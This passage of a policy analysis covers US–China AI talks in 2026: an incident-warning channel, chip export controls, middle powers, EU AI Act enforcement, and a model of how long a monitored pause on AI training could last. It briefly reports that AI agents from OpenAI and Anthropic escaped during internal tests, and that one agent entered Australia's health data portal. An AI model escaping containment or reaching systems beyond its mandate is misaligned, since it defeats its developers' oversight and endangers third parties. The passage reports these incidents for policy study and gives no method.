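Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963 without agreeing which events to report on it. Eight years later they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. There is therefore precedent for opening a channel before agreeing what must be reported on it. But AI incidents have become common much faster than nuclear accidents did, and an eight-year wait for such an agreement would make a US–China AI channel nearly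 useless.

**Staff.** Somebody on duty has to be able to tell an escaped agent from an ordinary hacker. Triolo thought the channel would need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, added that an incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical systems should quickly reach both leaders. So the staff would also need the authority to contact officials far above them at any hour.

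**Protection of secrets.** A notice has to include enough detail for the recipient to find and stop the intrusion. The same details may reveal how a laboratory tests its models, or a weakness that the recipient's own hackers could use. A sender could perhaps include only the network addresses the agent used and the systems it reached, and leave out how the developer built it. Triolo thought a channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

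A government notified of an accident involving another country's AI agent can respond by blocking the agent, repairing the damage and asking questions. It must also decide whether to believe the notice, because a government that had attacked deliberately would also claim it was an accident. Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without a shared understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A record of honest notices about minor incidents would make a later notice about a serious one easier to believe, which supports a fairly low threshold for notification.

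A call between the two governments also helps only if the recipient answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

By mid-November the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, what they would have to report or how the recipient should respond, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They do not appear to have published anything on protecting secrets either. People briefed on the preparations told Reuters that the mechanism was not yet operational and that warnings still depended on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Direct contact may be good enough for a problem that develops over weeks,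 but perhaps not for one caused by AI agents, which can do a great deal of damage in a weekend.

An unfinished channel still has some value. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need to make a habit of talking before a crisis occurs. Officials could begin by discussing minor incidents and learn which questions the other side asks.

### From Bessent's speech to the eve of Miami

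Bessent described the next steps in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to set up the direct line for alerts and to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also listed the trade and investment boards and the $30 billion tariff framework among the year's achievements.

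Cooperation on testing is a larger request than cooperation on warnings, even if the two sides only compare methods. China's public summary of the September agreement did not mention testing. The idea has some support in the Chinese press. In a Caixin column (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, who was not speaking for the Chinese government, argued that the next subject worth discussing was what developers must do before they release a system.

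In the days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the United States took two steps that China was bound to dislike. On 15 November the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and India, had signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. It calls for coordinated action against economic coercion and joint work to stop the theft and smuggling of AI technology. Mao Ning said that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings. The next day the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls.

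The leaders still met on 19 November and, by Bessent's account, reached their understanding on human involvement in military decisions. Trump also told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards for AI. When asked what these would be, he said the two had not discussed definitions, according to Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, a Romanian account of the interview.

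It is unclear whether the formal round due in November took place. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that officials were preparing it for 27 November within the trade-consultation mechanism. Neither government appears to have confirmed by early December that the delegations met. The two governments may have counted their discussions in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that the two sides would work on warnings and testing that week. Expectations were low. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was to begin a conversation about how each country sees the risks.

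Other talks between the two governments did go ahead that month. Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola* reports that the trade board's working group on farming held its first meeting in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, around the time Trump threatened new tariffs of up to 20 percent on China and other economies. Defence officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and two weeks later a military working group met in Shanghai to discuss how to avoid dangerous encounters at sea. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that the armed forces were also drafting a memorandum on preventing accidents, but that disagreement within the US administration had slowed it. The delay came even though both sides have long experience of the danger.

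As of 3 December, Trump and Xi were due to meet within days at the G20 summit in Miami, for the fourth time that year. A G20 agreement on AI looked unlikely. In July, Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* that Washington had pared back the summit's agenda. Washington later asked the group not to govern AI. Anything new on AI would probably have to come from the two leaders themselves.

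### Did agreement on AI depend on trade?

The two governments used the same negotiators and meetings to discuss AI and trade, and a White House fact sheet covered both. No public evidence shows that either made a concession on one conditional on the other. The coal purchases and the longer truce carried no conditions about AI, and the incident channel carried none about chips.

Governments can keep such conditions secret. In 1962 John F. Kennedy privately promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey as part of the settlement over Cuba, and the public did not learn of it for years. The evidence should therefore include what each side did when the other gave it a reason to retaliate. If China had made its cooperation on AI depend on access to chips, the rule of 16 November would have been an obvious moment to withdraw that cooperation, but Xi did not do so in Shenzhen.

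This evidence is incomplete, because a government can also show displeasure by quietly postponing a meeting of officials. If China postponed the round planned for 27 November because of the chip rule, that would be the first real sign in these talks that the two issues are linked. The case that they are separate would be much stronger if the round went ahead.

The AI talks do depend loosely on trade. The same two men run both the AI and trade talks, and the trade truce that gives them a reason to keep meeting expires in January. If the truce collapsed, the AI talks would probably stop too, though neither government has made them conditional on it. China has broken off talks over an unrelated dispute before. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, it suspended climate talks and cancelled military meetings on safety at sea. The AI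 talks therefore carry one of the main risks of linkage, that a dispute over another issue will end them, without the benefit that a concession on another issue could bring.

### Why the results are modest

Keeping chips out of the talks probably helped the two governments agree quickly. Only three weeks passed between Reuters' first report of the planned talks and the announcement of the channel. A deal that included chips would have involved the Commerce Department, the chip companies and very likely Congress. In December, members of Congress planned to use the annual defence bill to tighten their oversight of chip licences for China and to close the gap that lets Chinese firms use restricted chips through cloud services, UA.News reports. They would have been unlikely to welcome a president offering those chips in return for safety promises, just as their predecessors intervened in Nixon's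 trade deal with Moscow.

The Geneva meeting seems to support the same conclusion, since China raised export controls there and the meeting produced nothing. But by 2026, that summer's incidents had also made warnings more valuable to both sides, and the officials in charge were now close to the leaders. Geneva might therefore have failed even if nobody had raised export controls.

The opposite view is that the results are modest because neither side offered anything in exchange for more. The two governments agreed only to talk, to warn each other and to keep people involved in major military decisions, and two months after the Washington summit the warning system did not yet work. Neither promised to test models before release or to hold back dangerous open models. China has little reason to do these things without getting something in return, and Washington offered nothing, although it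 could have bargained with the H200 licences or the November chip rule.

This argument is right about what each side gave up, but it assumes that Washington wanted demanding commitments from China and failed to make the concessions needed to get them. There is little evidence that Washington wanted such commitments. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he declared that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Testing and limits would normally bind both countries, so a government that does not want them at home has little reason to bargain for them abroad. When Bessent spoke on 20 November about "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, he said that the best defence was for American laboratories to keep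 their lead, according to The Straits Times. He did not suggest asking Beijing to restrain the companies that publish those models.

Even with chips on the agenda, the talks might not have produced a larger deal. McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most the two countries can agree to, because the United States is ahead and China is near enough to believe it can catch up. The talks cannot show whether he is right, since neither side is known to have proposed an exchange involving chips.

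On the public record, the lack of demand for burdensome commitments explains more about the talks than the lack of trading does, though this reading would be wrong if a secret bargain came to light. The lack of trading also matters less for the incident channel than for anything more ambitious. Most of what the channel still needs is work that each government can begin at home, such as requiring its companies to report incidents and finding people who can understand the reports. Selling China more chips would not speed up either task.

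## How states with less leverage gain influence

The incident channel connects only Washington and Beijing. It leaves out Australia, whose health data portal an American AI agent entered in June 2026, and every other country that such an accident could affect. These countries don't lead in arms or frontier AI, but some make products that both the United States and China need, and the European Union controls access to a large market. Others try to mediate between the two rivals or outnumber them. Their success usually depends on how much they need from the United States in other domains.

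### Parts of the chip chain

Four US partners hold parts of the chip supply chain that nobody can soon replace. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, Taiwan has TSMC, Japan supplies other equipment and materials, and South Korea has the memory-chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) cites a projection that South Korea would account for about 19 percent of world chip output by 2025 and more than 60 percent of memory chips.

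If one of these supplies stopped, American AI developers would soon run short, and new factories take years to build. The four governments therefore have great leverage over Washington in principle. None of them has publicly used it to ask for anything on AI safety. If they cut off supplies, their companies would lose some of their best customers, and all four governments rely on American military support. If Taiwan withheld chips from the United States, it would risk losing the help it would need against a Chinese attack.

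The Dutch and Japanese governments can use their leverage over China more easily, but they do not fully control it, because Washington can override them with the foreign direct product rule. If they had refused to introduce their own restrictions in 2023, Washington would probably have imposed a ban instead. Because refusing would change so little, they can't demand much in return for agreeing. They can still influence which machines the rules cover and when the rules take effect, because Washington needs Dutch and Japanese officials to enforce them. Washington also has to worry that ASML and its Japanese competitors will redesign their machines to avoid American parts.

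South Korea did get something in return. It had enough leverage to soften American export controls for a few years, although Washington kept the power to tighten them again. More than half of South Korea's chip exports went to China in 2024, Tran reports, and Samsung and SK Hynix run factories there that need American equipment. When the 2022 controls threatened those factories, Seoul negotiated exemptions that let the companies import the equipment without a license for each shipment. This gave them time to reconsider investments worth billions of dollars. In mid-2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might withdraw the exemptions, and in August it announced that they would end. It then moved the companies to yearly approvals.

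### What the Gulf states trade

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) buy chips, but they also offer money and energy that American companies want for new data centres. The terms they can get depend on a debate in Washington over AI exports. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) draws on dozens of interviews to describe three strategies for those exports.

| Strategy | Who gets the best American chips and models | What a Gulf state can do |
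|---|---|---|
| Control | A small club of close allies | Very little, since it is outside the club |
| Diffusion | Almost any buyer, as fast as possible | Pay for them |
| Leverage | Buyers that accept terms set country by country | Meet the conditions, or bargain over them |

Supporters of control expect AI to transform the balance of power within years. They fear that a host government could steal a model's weights from a data centre in its territory, or seize the building, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. They also think that a race among four or five AI powers would leave each less time for testing than a race between two. Supporters of diffusion expect AI to spread over decades, much as electricity did. They think refusing to sell would mainly send customers to China.

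The leverage strategy matters most for AI safety. Winter-Levy describes a proposal by researchers Lennart Heim and Cullen O'Keefe that buyers of American chips report AI incidents, protect model weights from theft and set up safety institutes. But Washington could use the same chips to ask a Gulf state to drop Huawei, change its votes at the United Nations or make peace with Israel. A buyer will concede only so much, so each of these requests reduces what Washington can get on safety.

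The Emirati company G42 has already made such a bargain, reportedly selling its stakes in Chinese firms and removing its Huawei equipment to win approval for a partnership with Microsoft. G42 made these concessions before the export licenses came through, and Microsoft complained about how long they took. Emirati sources told Winter-Levy that the Chinese government pointed to the delay as proof that Washington was unreliable.

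Turning to China was a weak alternative for the Gulf states at the time, because China couldn't make enough advanced chips for itself, but they kept the option open. Winter-Levy reports that Saudi Arabia invested $400 million in Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai. In May 2025, Trump and the UAE announced a very large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The chip rule of November 2026 required licenses for the UAE but made an exception for approved buyers, which is close to the leverage strategy.

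A Gulf state may gain bargaining power once the data centres are running. If American companies come to rely on computing power in Abu Dhabi, its government will control a supply they need. The advantage would probably be modest, because chips go out of date within a few years and the replacements would again require American approval.

### Access to the European market

The European Union has only about 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to The Korea Times' opinion article *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), but it has several hundred million fairly rich consumers. A company that wants to sell them a general-purpose AI model must follow the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

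The EU's AI law did little for European regulators before they could enforce it. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that in May 2026 they still depended on what developers chose to show them. OpenAI had offered them access to a cybersecurity model, but Anthropic had met with them four or five times without giving them access to Mythos. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos without any legal power to demand it, presumably because Anthropic found its expertise useful. A state with skilled testers can evidently learn things that regulators of a much larger market may not learn through market size alone.

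Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The fines can reach 3 percent of a company's yearly sales. In extreme cases, the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports.

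So far the office has only asked questions. In late August it sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, it asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. In the other, it asked more than 30 companies about their training data and copyright. In the autumn the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the agents that had escaped during tests. The Commission is planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly as early as December, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, though a spokesperson would confirm only the requests.

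Those requests may still be useful to other countries, because the AI Act legally requires developers to report serious incidents. An incident channel needs such a requirement, and American federal law lacks one. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported their incidents, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Brussels may therefore hold information about American laboratories that Beijing, and perhaps Washington, would want. But Virkkunen also said that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, partly because the companies do not always know what their agents are doing.

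The Act may not fully cover the incidents because it exempts research, and the agents escaped during internal tests. Lawyers dispute whether it applies (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risks during research, an interpretation that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably challenge in court.

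American pressure also constrains the EU. Trump has accused it of using its technology laws against American firms. In August 2025 he threatened to impose higher tariffs and limit exports of American chips to countries with digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. According to Winter-Levy, JD Vance said shortly before becoming vice president that American support for NATO should depend on the EU loosening its rules for social media. These threats link European regulation to trade, chips and defence, three areas where a break with the United States would be painful for Europe.

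Such threats do not necessarily stop the EU from acting. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million under a different law, despite the risk of American retaliation. Acting on AI may be harder, because European companies use American models to find and repair weaknesses in their software, and the suspension of Fable 5 in June showed that Washington can cut them off. If Brussels withdrew a leading model from the market, it would cause the loss of access that European users most fear from Washington. A fine or a compulsory evaluation would harm them much less. The slow start could also be normal procedure, since Virkkunen said that the first step is always a request for information.

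The Commission's powers are weaker against open-weight models, since it could fine a developer with sales in Europe but could not recall downloaded copies.

### Brokers between rival rules

Tran argues that technically capable states on good terms with both Washington and Beijing can gain influence by credibly auditing and certifying AI systems. Neither rival can see inside the other's systems, and even developers can't fully explain how their own models work, so governments have to rely on procedures like these and on whoever runs them. Tran calls such countries technological swing states and studies three of them.

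South Korea delays and hedges, avoiding a final choice between the two powers for as long as it can. Singapore practises selective alignment, working with different partners on different subjects. It hosts many data centres and undersea cables. In 2019 it published a framework for managing AI that draws on international standards, and some industry groups have adopted it. India mediates disagreements over goals. When it hosted the G20 summit in 2023, it gave economic development and inclusion more prominence on an agenda that had centred on risk. Tran finds similar language in later AI negotiations.

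A broker has changed an outcome if somebody behaves differently because of its work. Korea meets this test best because the United States exempted its factories, though the exemptions came from Korea's position in the chip supply chain. Korea did not mediate, since China gave nothing in return, and the exemptions didn't concern AI safety. Singapore changed how some companies document their systems. Despite its good standing with both powers, it is among the countries that now need licenses under the American chip rule of November 2026.

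India's influence shows mostly in wording. Its AI summit in February 2026 produced a non-binding declaration and only voluntary promises from companies, a weakness criticized in the Mint opinion article *With China and the US locked in an AI race*. The wording can matter later because negotiators often start from an earlier text. Tran's study contains no evidence that this wording led a developer or a great power to give anything up.

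Tran doesn't claim to offer a full causal theory. The choice of cases may also make the strategy look more effective than it is, because all three are countries that Tran considers influential. So the study can't show how many others tried to mediate without gaining influence.

Britain, which is not one of Tran's cases, may have come closer to changing what the United States and China would accept. In November 2023, it persuaded both to support a declaration at its Bletchley Park summit warning that advanced AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. That was also only a statement, and the agreement had broken down by the Paris summit in February 2025, where China endorsed the final text while the United States and Britain refused. The United States and China negotiated directly with each other to reach their 2026 agreement on an incident channel.

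Brokers could matter more if the United States and China ever want inspections. China might accept Singaporean or Swiss inspectors in a data centre even if it would never admit American ones. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals offering about $10 million in funding, lists neutral verification among the roles the foundation hopes such countries will play. These countries would have to build the skills before anyone asked for them, and their inspectors would need protection from pressure by both sides. A country that imports all its advanced chips from American companies might struggle to convince Beijing that it was neutral.

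### Who takes part, and where

States without much to sell or withhold can still try to act together through the United Nations General Assembly, where each has a vote. In 2024 the Assembly adopted one resolution promoted by the United States, on safe and trustworthy AI, and another promoted by China, on helping poorer countries develop the technology. It has since set up an international scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI governance, but neither the resolutions nor these new forums can require a developer to test a model.

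Participation in international AI governance is very uneven. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that seven countries had joined all seven of the prominent non-UN AI initiatives it examined, while 118 had joined none. Some of these initiatives, such as the G7's, began among a few rich states, so the count partly measures whom the organisers invited. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) gives figures for a wider range of bodies.

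| Body or text | States taking part | Notable features |
|---|---|---|
| OECD principles on AI | 47 adherents in 2024 | Includes non-members such as Brazil and Argentina |
| Friends of the G7's Hiroshima process | 54 and the EU | Includes India, Kenya, Laos and Vietnam |
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | 28, counting the EU | Includes the United States and China |
| Paris summit statement, 2025 | More than 60 | Without the United States and Britain |
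| US-led declaration on military AI | 58 by the end of 2024 | States only |
| UN group of friends led by the United States and Morocco | About 70 | Mostly richer states |
| UN group of friends led by China and Zambia | About 80 | Mostly developing states |

These numbers are weak evidence of who decides. Natorski finds that governments often consult companies and campaigners first and then settle the text among themselves, and that the United States had strong influence even in bodies led by others. The chairman of the OECD talks looked for principles that the United States could accept. When the Council of Europe drafted its convention on AI and human rights, it moved the most sensitive negotiations behind closed doors at the request of the United States.

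### Forum shopping

With so many bodies covering the same subject, a government can take an issue to whichever one suits it. Cihon, Maas and Kemp call this forum shopping in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). A government may move an issue between bodies, leave a body, create a new one, or play several against each other.

A small state can in principle do all of this as easily as a large one, but Cihon and colleagues observe that success in practice depends on power and that the United States has led most of the successful cases. In one case they describe, developing countries wanted to discuss intellectual property in a UN trade body where they had many votes. Richer states pushed the subject into a specialised agency and then into the World Trade Organization, despite the developing countries' protests.

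Much of the difference in states' influence comes from the threat to leave. An AI body that loses the United States or China loses most of the companies it was meant to govern, so the other members will rewrite a text to keep either country. They have less reason to do that for Peru, because they can carry on without it. Attending meetings also costs money, and a ministry with three AI specialists can't follow a dozen processes on several continents, while a large foreign ministry can send somebody to each.

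France and Canada created an international forum on AI despite an American veto, but it did not gain much influence. They proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, and after the United States blocked it in the G7, the talks moved to the OECD. The Global Partnership on AI started in 2020 with 14 states and the EU, and grew to 29 members. But Natorski reports that it suffered from uncertain funding, an unclear mandate and the dominance of its two founders, and in 2024 the members tied it more closely to the OECD.

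Weaker states have sometimes succeeded through treaties, as they did with the landmine treaty in the 1990s and later the cluster munitions treaty. Those treaties worked because each member could destroy its own weapons. But a ban on dangerous AI training runs would not prevent any for now if the only countries that signed it were those that cannot afford such runs.

China recently chose to create a new body. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). China had first proposed it a year earlier (Gokce, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*, 2026). The organization will be based in Shanghai, and its stated aims are cooperation and AI that is safe, fair and beneficial. Xinhua's summary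 of the agreement doesn't mention any power to test models or carry out inspections.

The founders of the new Chinese-led organisation include Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, and the news site Arab48 also lists Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, Venezuela, Belarus and ten African states. Russia also joined. Natorski found that Russia and Belarus had consistently opposed UN resolutions on AI, so both were more willing to join a Chinese-led body than to support rules made by all states. China still says that the UN should be the main channel. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, calls for a UN-centred system and presents the new organisation as a Chinese contribution to global governance. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing.

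Poor countries can benefit from the rivalry between forums. Laos belongs to both the G7's group of friends and the Shanghai organisation, which Brazil has also joined after adopting the OECD principles. Both countries can take training or technology from either side, and both sides have a reason to keep offering it. This gets them a better share of AI's benefits but gives them little say over how OpenAI or DeepSeek tests a model, which neither set of forums controls.

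### A coalition that commits first

The most ambitious proposals call for middle powers to act without waiting for the United States and China. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match either country alone, but that together they can keep some freedom of choice. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) proposes that Britain help organise them, and the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* suggests sharing the cost of advanced AI research. Catching up would be slow and difficult, since the United States and China released 73 leading models in 2024 and all other countries together released 13.

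According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU members open their combined market only to developers that test models before release and accept independent audits. The countries would also share testing facilities and incident reports. More than 30 political leaders have backed a related call for an international AI agency.

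Adding smaller markets to a coalition can lead a developer to comply with rules it would otherwise reject. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the EU market is worth 15 units a year to a developer, that Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil are worth 3 each, and that complying with safety rules costs 20. If only the EU required the rules, the developer would leave the EU rather than comply. If all five required them, it would comply, because the markets together are worth 27. The coalition could lose two of the smaller members and still succeed with 21, but if it lost three, the total would fall to 18 and the developer would leave.

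Testing and audits probably cost developers little compared with sales, in which case the EU could require them on its own. A coalition of states matters more for expensive demands, such as delaying a release for months. If a developer changes a model to satisfy the coalition, users elsewhere may get the safer version too. But members would have to do without the best models while a developer refused to comply, and they could not stop it from training more dangerous ones for use in its home country.

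The coalition would also face a trade-off that Cihon and colleagues call breadth versus depth, because rules strict enough to achieve much would attract few members. They suggest starting with a critical mass, a group just large enough to make a difference, and letting others join later. The United States would have a strong incentive to keep the group below that size, and could offer one member chip licenses while threatening another with tariffs. It has already used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain, its closest partner in testing AI, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations. LaForge and Orr want the coalition to have a plan ready for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. Japan and South Korea, two of the richest markets on their list outside Europe, would have to sign it while relying on American troops for defense.

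## How a frontier AI safety negotiation could be structured

A coalition of smaller markets might persuade developers to test their models, but it could not cap training runs in the United States and China. Those two governments would have to agree on caps themselves. American analysts disagree about how to reach such an agreement, especially about whether chips should be part of the bargain.

### Should chips be on the table?

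Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks Washington should consider loosening its chip controls in exchange for an AI safety pact, because he believes the controls did not stop China from building powerful AI. He also calls them "an act of aggression", according to the news site Domino Theory.

However, Beijing has reason to admit inspectors in exchange for lifting the controls only if the controls hurt China. If they limit how much AI China can run, as seems likely, Washington would be giving up something important that it could not take back, because the chips would keep working even if China later abandoned its safety commitments. McGuire says that loosening the controls would gamble American security on China's goodwill. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, also rejects "chips for safety"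 and considers a grand bargain to ease AI competition neither realistic nor desirable. The Trump administration seems to agree. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

McGuire would have Washington hold narrow talks while tightening the controls. It would tell Beijing at the outset that the talks covered only safety, and it would close the loopholes that let Chinese firms smuggle chips, rent them abroad or make them with American technology. He estimates that China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026, so he thinks Washington can still apply plenty of pressure. The alternatives he sees are trusting China or waiting for an AI disaster that frightens its leaders.

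Anthropic supports tighter controls for a different reason. In a May 2026 policy memo, it argued that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release products sooner and test them less, and both governments will hesitate to regulate. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would profit from the policy it recommends. Its argument leaves out competition among American companies, which would continue no matter how far China fell behind.

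Paul Triolo replied that the memo does not explain how safety talks would survive the diplomatic damage, and that publicly blaming Chinese progress on theft and loopholes "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier". Events since then only partly support him. Washington tightened its controls three days before the Shenzhen summit, and the leaders still reached their understanding on military AI. But that understanding was about a principle, while technical talks need engineers to explain their methods, and a government can tell its engineers to say little without cancelling a meeting. China can also retaliate. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures that week, and that its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to lapse later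 in November.

Others want to keep chips out of the safety talks without using the talks as cover for more pressure. Instead of a negotiation, MacCarthy and Schonander want each country to describe how it tests models and reduces risks, without making its own precautions depend on the other's. They credit the word "parallel" for this approach to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. They also would not demand that China restrict its open models.

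McGuire agrees that chips should stay off the agenda, so his dispute with MacCarthy and Schonander is mostly about the purpose of the talks. He wants the talks to lead eventually to limits on what each country builds. A purely parallel process can only produce steps that each government would take anyway. MacCarthy and Schonander accept this limitation for now and think that restrictions on releases might follow once the two sides trust each other more. They do not explain why trust alone would make China accept a limit that kept it behind.

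### What to settle alone and what to trade

Experience in past talks seems to make people less hopeful about what the US and Chinese governments can settle. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked 13 experts to rate 12 possible topics for their value and for the chance that official talks would make progress. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China, and the other six worked on AI safety or in unofficial dialogues. The former officials thought progress was more likely than not on only two topics, which were nuclear risk and using new AI models to find and fix weaknesses in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every topic.

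When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, the leading topics were nuclear risk, AI that helps people make weapons of mass destruction, biosecurity controls on models, and misuse by non-state actors. The sample was tiny and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts, but the result is plausible because most of these topics concern dangers from people neither government controls.

Governments can settle such topics alone, along with incident warnings. Each side has leverage in the transnational domain because it knows things about its own laboratories that the other would like to know. This leverage lasts a long time, because every new model gives both sides something new to learn, but it is too weak to secure a cap on training runs.

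A cap would probably have to be part of a trade, and the leverage for that is economic. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay, summarises political scientist William Norris's conditions for economic pressure. One is that the concession must be small enough for the target to bear, so Washington might get China to hold back a particular dangerous model, but not to accept permanent inferiority.

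Washington should offer things it can easily withdraw, which favours renting computing power over selling chips. Under the rule of November 2026, it can license a data centre in Malaysia to serve a Chinese company and later refuse to renew the licence. The company would keep any model it had already trained, but it would lose the means to train the next one. China could likewise license its minerals for a few months at a time.

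This leverage lasts only until the other side finds a substitute. If McGuire's figure of 2 percent is roughly right, China will want foreign computing power for several years, though Beijing may prefer a shortage to dependence. American dependence on Chinese minerals should also last for years. The two periods are unlikely to end at the same time, and whichever government finds a substitute first will have less reason to stay in the agreement.

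### Who sits at the table

MacCarthy and Schonander want both countries to send senior officials and experts to technical talks, to avoid repeating the mismatch in Geneva. In July they mentioned a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's top committee. He would have the authority to commit the government, but he could not discuss how to test a model.

Most of the experts work for companies, so Singer wants Washington to work with the leading developers to prepare for the talks, while remembering that they have interests of their own. He would let the two sides compare how they organise red teams, which try to make a model misbehave before its release. They would not share the prompts they use to extract sensitive data, or knowledge in fields such as biology that could increase the danger. Kimmel suggests inviting public comments before the talks, as Washington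 did for the US–China Board of Trade.

The developers' leverage is also transnational, and each new model renews it, because officials who understood the last one may not understand the next. A company that helps prepare the talks could steer them away from tests it expects to fail. Government testing institutes are the best protection against this, because their staff can tell when a company's technical objection is really a commercial one.

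Talks on limits would also need officials who can grant chip and mineral licences. These officials should meet separately from the engineers, so that a dispute over licences does not stop work on testing. Bessent and He Lifeng already handle both trade and AI, so they could link the two sets of talks when a deal required it.

### How long a pause could hold

Even if both governments wanted to stop training more capable models, each would fear that the other was continuing in secret. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) works out how much monitoring would deter both from cheating and when that monitoring would become too expensive.

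In the model, one country is six months behind the leader. This follower gets about 81 percent of its early progress by learning from the leader. It learns less as the gap closes, so if the leader stopped, the follower would need twelve months to catch up. But both countries' computing power doubles every six months, even during a pause. A follower that began cheating a year into the pause would therefore catch up in 8.6 months, and one that began two years in would take 5.7 months, even though its visible distance from the leader had not changed.

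In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that advances in secret gets 3.2 if the other does not find out in time. If the other does find out, it resumes its own programme and both get 1. The threat to resume is believable because a country that kept waiting would get only 0.6. A cheater with a probability *q* of being caught therefore expects 3.2 − 2.2*q*, which equals the 2.5 it would get by staying honest when *q* is about 32 percent.

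Let *m* be the average number of discoveries a month that monitoring would make if a country were cheating, and *w* the number of months before a discovery comes too late. The chance of catching a cheater in time is 1 − e^(−*m* × *w*), so a chance of 32 percent requires

*m* × *w* ≥ 0.383

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × *m*. Neither will accept a loss greater than 1.5, its gain from pausing instead of racing, so *m* can be at most about 0.056 and *w* must be at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring strong enough to deter cheating lowers each country's payoff by more than the pause raises it.

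The date moves a great deal when the assumptions change.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which both would still agree to pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| A country needs one month to respond to a discovery | 14.8 |
| A country needs two months to respond | 10.9 |
| Both must do the same safety research, and can verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
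| The leader would win 55 percent of control in a race, not half | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and learns nothing from it | Never |

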